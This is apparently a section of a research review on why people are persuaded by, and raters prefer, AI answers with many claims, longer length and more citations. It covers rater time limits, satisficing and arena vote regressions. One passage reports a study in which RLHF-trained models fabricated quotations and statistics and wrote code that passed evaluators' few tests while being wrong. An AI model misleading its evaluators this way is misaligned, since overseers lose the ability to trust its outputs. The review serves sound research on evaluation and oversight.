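The speed limit changed several things at once. The constrained AI wrote less than a fifth as many words per message, made a third as many claims, and kept people waiting a minute and a half for each reply. People enjoyed these conversations 6.4 points less on a 100-point scale. A cleaner test would hold length and timing constant and replace some claims with padding, but no condition did this.

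The R² of 0.89 is calculated from 13 averages. Averaging removes nearly all the differences between individual people, so the figure does not mean that claims explain 89% of why someone changes their mind. Almost any trait that separates fluent AI from hurried humans would also fit these averages fairly well. The fit was just as close among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone, which supports the claims explanation, but those fits rest on even fewer points.

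Individual conversations have a different problem because participants could stop after the second turn. Someone who is interested and open to persuasion may well stay longer and hear more claims, in which case their openness would partly cause the number of claims.

Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 54% but did not significantly increase their persuasiveness (+1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5). The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, the debaters' 54% increase would have gained them about 1.6 points. That is inside the interval, so the result is consistent with the claims explanation. The experiment was too imprecise to detect the predicted effect.

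The constrained AI made about 12 claims and the coached debaters fewer than 5, yet they persuaded equally well. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, the AI should have led by about 3.6 points. Either the debaters chose better claims, or much of what the AI lost under the speed limit had to do with length and delay. Consistent with this, in a regression across all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI when the number of claims was held constant, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .07).

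Suppose that claims do cause persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons, which their data cannot separate:

- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People use the argument-count heuristic.

Only the last involves being fooled by volume itself. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). This would be expected if they relied more on the heuristic, but people who know less also have more to learn from each claim.

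A follow-up survey five to ten months later found weak evidence against the heuristic. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought should fade faster. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect. The comparison is rough, though, because both remaining effects were so small.

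### Whether people notice the false claims

After each conversation in the 2026 study, participants said whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

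This is the best evidence so far that listeners would mind errors but miss them. However, the question was about dishonesty, and someone who notices a wrong date may think it an honest mistake. The accuracy scores also come from software that makes errors, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, a correlation this close to zero makes it unlikely that people were quietly discounting the false claims.

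The gap in R² between all claims (0.89) and accurate claims (0.75) is weaker evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues take it to suggest that claims persuade whether or not they are true. But to count accurate claims, the software must extract each claim and then judge its accuracy, and the second step adds noise that would lower the R² by itself. With 13 data points, a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

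Persuasive conversations need not contain many errors. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the 2025 information prompt to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and had it talk to 1,500 British adults about 60 of the same issues. The same fact-checking procedure rated 95.7% of its claims accurate, and people who saw no warning still moved 12.6 points towards its position. That shift somewhat overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers chose issues on which people had proved persuadable.

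Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the 0.70 in the 2025 study. However, the older figure averages over all eight prompts, most of which produced few claims. Under the information prompt, the commercial models in the third 2025 experiment made about 22 claims per conversation, or roughly three per message if those conversations had the usual seven or so messages. The newer model may therefore have made fewer claims per message than its predecessors did under the same instructions, and its median conversation contained only 7 claims.

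The experiment mainly tested warnings. A label saying that people were talking to an AI made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. Another group was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide that aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, half as far as without this warning, although the chatbot made just as many claims per message. They also reported arguing back more in their heads. The same volume of claims can therefore be much less persuasive when people read them warily.

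### An opinion is not a rating

These experiments measured changes in political attitudes. Like the students in the older experiments, participants said how much they supported a policy, not how good the answers were.

Participants' reports about their partner are the closest these studies come to ratings. When the speed limit cut the AI's claims from 37 to 12, people rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and said they had learned 11.8 points less, both on 100-point scales. Their sense of being understood fell by about half as much. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model that added 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations also raised participants' ratings of how informative those conversations were by 3.3 points. Judgements of quality therefore seem to rise with the number of claims, although under the speed limit the messages were also much shorter and slower.

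What moves opinions may not move other judgements in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, the kind that shifted attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. So in their own fundraising experiment, they told the AI to focus on what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

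## How raters check claims when time is short

A rater may have to check an answer's claims to judge it well. Reading a claim takes a few seconds, but checking it can take minutes, so raters' votes depend on how much time they have, what they can look up, and how they treat the claims they don't have time to check.

### The rater's task

Some rating tasks don't require raters to check anything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models should use what they remember about a user, participants saw two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions required only an overall preference.

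In other tasks, raters judge truth directly. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people from Prolific judge single sentences from Gemini's answers. These raters could search the web, and they labelled a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. The researchers paid them by the hour, required them to pass a short quiz first, and told them to spend more time on fewer sentences.

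Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set strict time limits and paid more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading task. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, gave people the most freedom. Contractors from the pool that produces ChatGPT's training data reviewed short programs written by a model and could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks.

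Two smaller studies also timed raters. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) had people pick the better of two answers, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people compare stories.

| What people judged | Time spent |
|---|---|
| A preference pair, by picking the better answer | 45 seconds on average |
| Two stories of about 500 words each, on six qualities | 108 to 418 seconds (medians of different raters) |
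| One sentence, with web search | about 2.4 minutes on average |
| One answer about a long text | 3 minutes, the limit |
| One program, with the option of testing it | about 9 minutes, with a limit of 10 |
| One program, with a written review | about 50 minutes (median) |

At 2.4 minutes per sentence, a rater would need almost half an hour to check a twelve-sentence answer with one claim per sentence, and twice that to check both answers in a pair. Raters who spend 45 seconds on a pair cannot be checking every claim this way, though they may already know whether some are true. Some may not even read everything. A median of 108 seconds for two stories implies reading more than nine words a second, over twice a typical speed. The story study kept one unusually fast rater's data, partly because this person was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace.

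Raters who do search still make many mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters agreed with trained fact-checkers on 75.1% of sentences, and the majority verdict of several raters agreed on 80.6%. The disagreements include true sentences that raters rejected as well as false ones they accepted, so we can't tell from either figure how often a rater catches a false claim.

### Satisficing and fatigue

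Raters don't always agree with themselves. In the memory study, ten participants judged some pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so more often when they had first called that answer "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). People also disagree with one another when answers are close. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers who compared the most similar summaries agreed about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Either haste or careful judgement of two about equally good answers could produce such figures.

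In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chat models' answers out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to a simple greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, which suggests the rater had not read it carefully the first time.

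Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 large score changes on identical content to material that gave no one a reason to prefer anything, and only four to failures such as misreading. They argue that inattention cannot be the main cause, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. However, their examples mostly involve greetings and questions of value, so we can learn little from them about how people judge a list of factual claims.

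In 1991, Jon Krosnick proposed that when the best answer to a survey question would take a lot of thought, some people settle for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Mild satisficers search their memory less thoroughly, and extreme ones don't search it at all. Typical signs are choosing the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, and giving many different items the same rating. Satisficing should be more common when a question is hard and when people have little ability or motivation to answer it well.

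If the theory applies to rating, it predicts that a hurried rater will check one or two claims and trust the rest, or accept an answer with many claims as good enough. This prediction extrapolates from surveys, which mostly ask people about themselves. Raters instead judge claims that are true or false whatever they think, and somebody may later audit their verdicts.

The effect of fatigue is even more of an assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that change raters' judgements but gives no measurement. The Google DeepMind suggestion that tired raters fall back on "longer is better" was also a conjecture. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) did measure a decline, in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 in the first batch to as much as 1.9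 in the last, and agreement fell in the later batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three, and none of them was rating AI answers.

In the fuzzy-sets study, quality fell by 0.08 an hour when people simply picked the better response in a pair. But each method had only five annotators, and the method the paper proposes had the smallest decline (0.03). By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that accuracy without help rose over a longer period, from 75.1% to 82.7%, when they returned to the same pool of raters for later experiments. Practice probably explains much of this, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Their results can't rule out a decline late in a session, because the analysis used only each person's first 28 ratings in those two rounds.

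### A model of limited checking

A simple model illustrates how a shortage of time could reward claim volume even if raters have no liking for it. All its numbers are invented. Suppose an answer gains v points for each claim that the rater doesn't challenge and loses c points for each false claim that the rater catches. A claim is true with probability p, and the rater catches a false one with probability d. A claim loses points only when it is false and the rater catches it, which happens with probability (1 − p)d. The average gain per claim is therefore

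v × [1 − (1 − p)d] − c × (1 − p)d = v − (v + c)(1 − p)d

Let v = 1, c = 4 and p = 0.5, so half the claims are false and the penalty for an error is four times the credit for an unchallenged claim. The rater has time to check six claims, picks them at random, and always judges them correctly. If the answer makes T claims, then d = min(1, 6/T).

| Claims in the answer | Chance of catching a false claim | Average gain per claim | Total gain |
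|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1.5 | −9 |
| 12 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −3 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 5 |

Half the claims in every row are true, yet the longest answer scores best. A rater who checks six claims finds three false ones on average. Each of those scores −4 instead of +1, so the expected penalty is 15 points. Beyond six claims, adding more of the same quality doesn't increase the penalty. Each added claim therefore raises the expected score by one point, and the answer breaks even at fifteen claims.

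If the rater has time for K checks, an answer breaks even at K(v + c)(1 − p)/v claims, as long as this is at least K. Doubling the checks from six to twelve raises the break-even point from 15 claims to 30. Greater accuracy lowers it, so with six checks an answer breaks even at nine claims if 70% are true, and at six, few enough for the rater to check them all, if 80% are true. The penalty in this example is therefore harsh on an inaccurate answer but has little effect on one with ordinary accuracy.

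The result depends most on the rater giving unchecked claims full credit. If the rater gave them no credit, every answer with six or more claims would score −9, and extra claims would gain nothing. The result also depends on the rater choosing which claims to check at random. A rater who could tell which claims looked suspicious, and spent all six checks on false ones, would impose a penalty of 30 points, and the answer would need 30 claims to break even. A rater might also reject the whole answer after finding a single error. The answer would then pass six random checks only once in 64 times, however many other claims it made.

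The model also assumes that checking is perfect and that every false claim is equally easy to catch. In practice, a policy could learn to make false claims that pass a check, which would lower d without adding any claims.

### Wrong answers with convincing evidence

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In their reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage from the QuALITY dataset and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages were around 5,000 tokens long, very roughly 3,800 words. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students from the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about a quarter of an hour. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a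 program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared a model's output before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, separately with two reward models. One was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. The other was a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

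Evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
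| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators' overall error rate also rose, from 42.9% to 58.5% with the task-specific reward model, which is worse than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out why. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

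In one example, the question was what would happen if funds for open-access journals were redirected. The untrained model gave general reasons for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up quotations about economic studies, full of growth rates and sums of money. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" pointed to it.

The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Checking that such a quotation was real would not expose the error. An evaluator would have to read enough of the surrounding text to see that the quotation didn't support the answer.

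On programming tasks, the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made the errors harder to find by reading. In one case, an evaluator wrongly accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

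These examples look like an effect of claim volume, because the trained model's argument about journals contained many more specific claims than the untrained model's. But Wen and colleagues didn't report the number of claims or the length of the arguments, so their study can't show whether evaluators were swayed by more evidence or by better-sounding evidence. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the untrained model's), so less effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes. The researchers didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the mistakes were due to haste.

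### Criticism of the training set-up

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the experiment made it almost impossible for the policy trained on the reading task to succeed honestly. They inspected the original code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. During training, the policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the correct answer for 86–88% of the questions.

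Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

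The original team's reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. The team says that many developers have to shorten texts, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check long sources in limited time. The second point is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation, as the evaluators in the experiment could, while the reward model couldn't check anything without the passage.

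The critique seriously weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. It does less damage to the measurements of the evaluators, who accepted wrong answers more often when the arguments were consistent and came with plausible evidence, even if an unusual training set-up produced those arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they examined the programming task less closely. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

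In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers and programs. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than before. Both this test and the critique suggest that it matters a great deal whether the reward is based on knowledge of what is correct.

### More time, money or knowledge

Giving raters more time isn't enough on its own. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors took a median of 50 minutes to review a program and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They still caught substantially fewer deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

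Jain and colleagues tested whether a bonus makes raters more accurate. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On a set of difficult sentences, accuracy without AI help was 67.3% for raters who weren't offered the bonus and 68.9% for those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus may have helped with the hardest of these sentences, where accuracy was 61.4% without it and 67.1% with it (p = .049).

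This result doesn't fit well with the idea that raters miss errors mainly because they don't care, like the uninvolved students in the persuasion experiments. But the raters were already paid by the hour and had been told why the task mattered, so they may have been fairly motivated without the bonus.

Subject knowledge should help more, since an expert can recognise some errors without looking anything up. This is one attraction of SciArena, a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. Experts still have to look up claims outside their specialty, and there are too few of them to rate everything.

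### Evidence works better than verdicts

Another approach is to do the searching for the rater. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of this output. They focused mainly on the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, because only 60.5% of its verdicts on these were right.

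| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other figures. Raters who saw a verdict tended to follow it, so it helped them when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. Those who saw only quotations and search results had to draw their own conclusions, so a wrong verdict couldn't mislead them.

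In another condition, raters saw two complete AI arguments, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of raters without help. This display contained twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it. Extra material may not help a rater much when time is already short.

The advantage of showing raters evidence is uncertain. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly beat no help (p = .023), and one such result in nine comparisons could well occur by chance. In the later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made them significantly less accurate.

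Dividing the sentences between the fact-checker and people may be more useful than helping people with all of them. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accepting its confident verdicts and using the majority vote of unaided people for the other 280 sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw search results and evidence, although practice may explain part of this gain because earlier participants could return. The combined figures are probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used for testing.

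This kind of help suits answers with many claims because it makes each check faster. In the model above, raters would be able to do more checks in the available time. But Jain and colleagues tested single sentences, and a rater given quotations for each of twelve claims may again read only a few of them.

### Critiques that make too many claims

AI-written critiques point raters to possible errors. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review model-written code by quoting parts of it and commenting on what is wrong with each. To create reliable test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each bug. When contractors compared critiques, they agreed with each other more with the bug's description than without it. This suggests that raters judge more consistently when they know where an error is.

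Each comment in a critique is itself a claim, so adding comments involves the same trade-off as adding claims to an answer. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain trivial complaints and invented bugs. Counting only the bugs caught would reward a critic for listing everything that might be wrong.

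The researchers could control this trade-off when choosing a critique. For each program, the system generated 28 candidates and selected the one with the highest value of

reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m favours critiques with more comments. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training, because to find out they would have to collect separate training data for each setting.

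Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed may well have stayed hidden. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, another contractor preferred these joint critiques to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. That preference could partly reflect the larger number of comments, so the separate ratings for thoroughness and invented problems are more informative.

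McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received a similarly poor rating.

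The comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a general sample. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the critique, as raters deferred to verdicts in the Google DeepMind study. Still, the reviewers confirmed serious problems in many answers that the original raters had rated perfect. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a chat model trained on the corrected ratings would make fewer errors.

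## What human preference votes reward: length, detail and citations

Some public websites have released tens of thousands of their users' preference votes and the answers they voted on, and researchers have looked for features that winning answers share. They have mostly counted words, formatting and citations, which are easier to count than claims.

### How a regression separates the features

Most of these analyses use the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. LMSYS starts from the Bradley-Terry model, gives each chat model an overall strength β, and adds a term for each feature of style:

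P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + … + γₖzₖ)

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. For length it is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, then rescales the result so that different features are comparable. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens matter more in short answers. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33 before rescaling, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02.

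The regression estimates a coefficient, γ, for each feature's effect on votes when the other features and the models' strengths are held fixed. LMSYS found a γ of 0.249 for length. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place on the leaderboard and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

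The estimates depend on which features the regression includes:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Lists seem more than three times as attractive when the regression leaves out length, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Length may in turn get the credit for something else that the regression leaves out, such as claims. In a linear regression this error has a simple formula. Let a be the true pull of length, b the true pull of claims, and ρ the correlation between the two, all in standard deviations. A regression that omits claims estimates the pull of length as

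a + ρb

If a = 0, b = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8 (invented values), the estimate is 0.24 even though length itself has no effect on raters' preferences. Logistic regression behaves roughly the same way. The figure of 0.249 could therefore come from raters who like long answers, raters who count claims, or raters who want the true information that longer answers tend to contain.

The β terms remove part of this problem. If a model generally writes long, good answers, its β term accounts for their quality. But the same model may also write more about subjects it knows well, and then the estimated effect of length still includes the effect of that knowledge. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

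Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, on which an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In its regression, users also preferred answers that took longer to load, though they probably don't like the delay itself. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a long wait with a more thorough answer, or that the regression omits some feature correlated with slowness. Similarly, users may not prefer length itself, although that is easier to believe than a preference for waiting.

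Two extensions of the method do not account for the number of claims. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emojis and emotional tone, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer an AI judge would prefer if both were the same length.

### Citations that don't support their claims

The analysis closest to counting claims is about citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public on answers by 13 models, nearly all with web search. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (γ = 0.334) and answers with more citations (γ = 0.209).

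Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. They used a version of Gemini to split each answer into pairs of a claim and a linked page, and to judge whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of each kind of pair to the regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect.

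Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. That is plausible, but the label "irrelevant" applies to the link, not the claim, and a true claim with a badly chosen link is still useful. When the researchers inspected cases labelled irrelevant, they found that some were inferences that went slightly beyond the source, while in others the model had invented a connection.

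Every pair also contains a claim, so an answer with more claims will usually have more pairs. The researchers don't report holding length fixed in this part of the analysis. Users who liked answers with more claims and ignored the links could have produced almost the same coefficients.

Contradicted claims are the most likely to be false, so a clear penalty for them would have shown that users notice at least some errors. They had no significant effect on votes, but they may have been too rare for a precise estimate.

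### Researchers' votes

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar website for questions about scientific literature. The study began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training, and collected 20,832 votes. When these researchers judged some pairs again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 68% in the memory study described earlier.

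For 3,000 of the votes, an AI model labelled the citations in the responses. The researchers' votes depended much less on the number of citations than the public's did, and much more on whether the citations supported the text.

| Feature | Search Arena, public | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
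| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – |

Length also had a weaker effect on votes than in Chatbot Arena, where the effect was about 0.25. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that their votes are less biased and more reliable.

The two websites differ in how answers are produced as well as in who votes. On SciArena, both models receive the same 30 passages from papers and answer in plain text, and another model removes any remaining formatting, so the answers probably vary less in length. If each website's coefficient is per standard deviation of length among its own answers, this narrower spread would produce a smaller coefficient even if researchers liked each extra word as much as other voters do. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the penalty of −0.154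 could come largely from the contradicting ones.

### The same votes with more held fixed

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers by two models. Their regression let the effects vary between models, subjects and question types.

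It also separated the number of citations from their variety, which Hou and colleagues measured with Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of an answer's citations goes to source i, its variety is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four citations to four different papers score 2, while four citations to the same paper score 0. The table shows by how many percentage points a difference of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning. The last two columns show results for AI judges that Hou and colleagues prompted to evaluate the SciArena pairs.

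| Feature | Researchers, SciArena | Researchers, ResearchQA | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 | −2.1 to +1.4 | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 | +9.4 to +11.1 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Share of content not in the other answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) | +11.3 to +18.0 | +9.2 |

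Researchers therefore preferred more varied but fewer citations. They probably disliked repeated citations of the same papers rather than extra sources, since a higher count with variety fixed mostly means more repetition. For example, eight citations divided evenly among four papers are only as varied as four citations, one to each.

Zhao and colleagues found small positive effects of length and citation count. Hou and colleagues later analyzed largely the same votes, but removed some and held more features fixed. They found a negative effect of citation count and no significant effect of length. Neither set of estimates is simply wrong, but the difference shows that one such coefficient reveals little about what raters want.

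The last feature in the table measures the share of an answer's content that the other answer doesn't match, not the number of extra claims. An answer with two claims, neither of which appears in the other answer, can therefore score higher than one with twelve claims, half of which appear in the other answer.

The AI judges received the answers but not the cited sources. On both datasets, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers, while Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their SciArena decisions unchanged. On ResearchQA, researchers penalised answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list by about 10 points, but none of the judges applied a significant penalty.

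Hou and colleagues also corrupted the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the answers. Wrong years or scrambled titles reduced how often the judges chose an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, while attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong past years had a larger effect than future years, even though a future year is impossible. The judges evidently respond to how references look, but these results don't show that they care whether a source supports a claim.

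### Experiments that change the answers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing the answers people see. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and gave them answers of at most three sentences with zero, one or five links. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions. The links played no part in writing the answers, so this design separates the effect of citations from that of extra claims.

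Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with valid links most. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. They hovered over a link, which revealed its address, in only 9.8% of the answers that had links. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so it overstates how certain these results are.

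If the result carries over to votes, links alone would not explain why Search Arena voters keep preferring answers with more citations. The extra text and claims that come with the links may be part of the reason. But the result may not carry over, because participants in this experiment rated one answer at a time, and five links may look more impressive next to an answer with one.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the accuracy and length of answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote versions of about 100 and 50 words, some correct and some with deliberate errors, and the researchers edited them by hand where necessary. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice that combines yoga with playing the flute.

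Wu and Aji asked 377 crowd workers and 20 people they call experts to compare the answers. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji then converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
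| Long, about three minor errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, about three major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, about three major errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while experts did the opposite. Major errors in a long answer lowered its score by 66 points among crowd workers and 270 among experts. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points among crowd workers and 133 among experts. The two groups therefore penalised shortness about equally and differed mainly in how much they penalised errors.

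Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). This suggests they missed the errors or didn't bother to look for them. If they had noticed the errors but valued the extra information more, a question about accuracy alone should have produced a larger gap.

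When GPT-4 judged the same answers, by contrast, it sometimes pointed out the errors in a long answer and still chose it over a short correct one.

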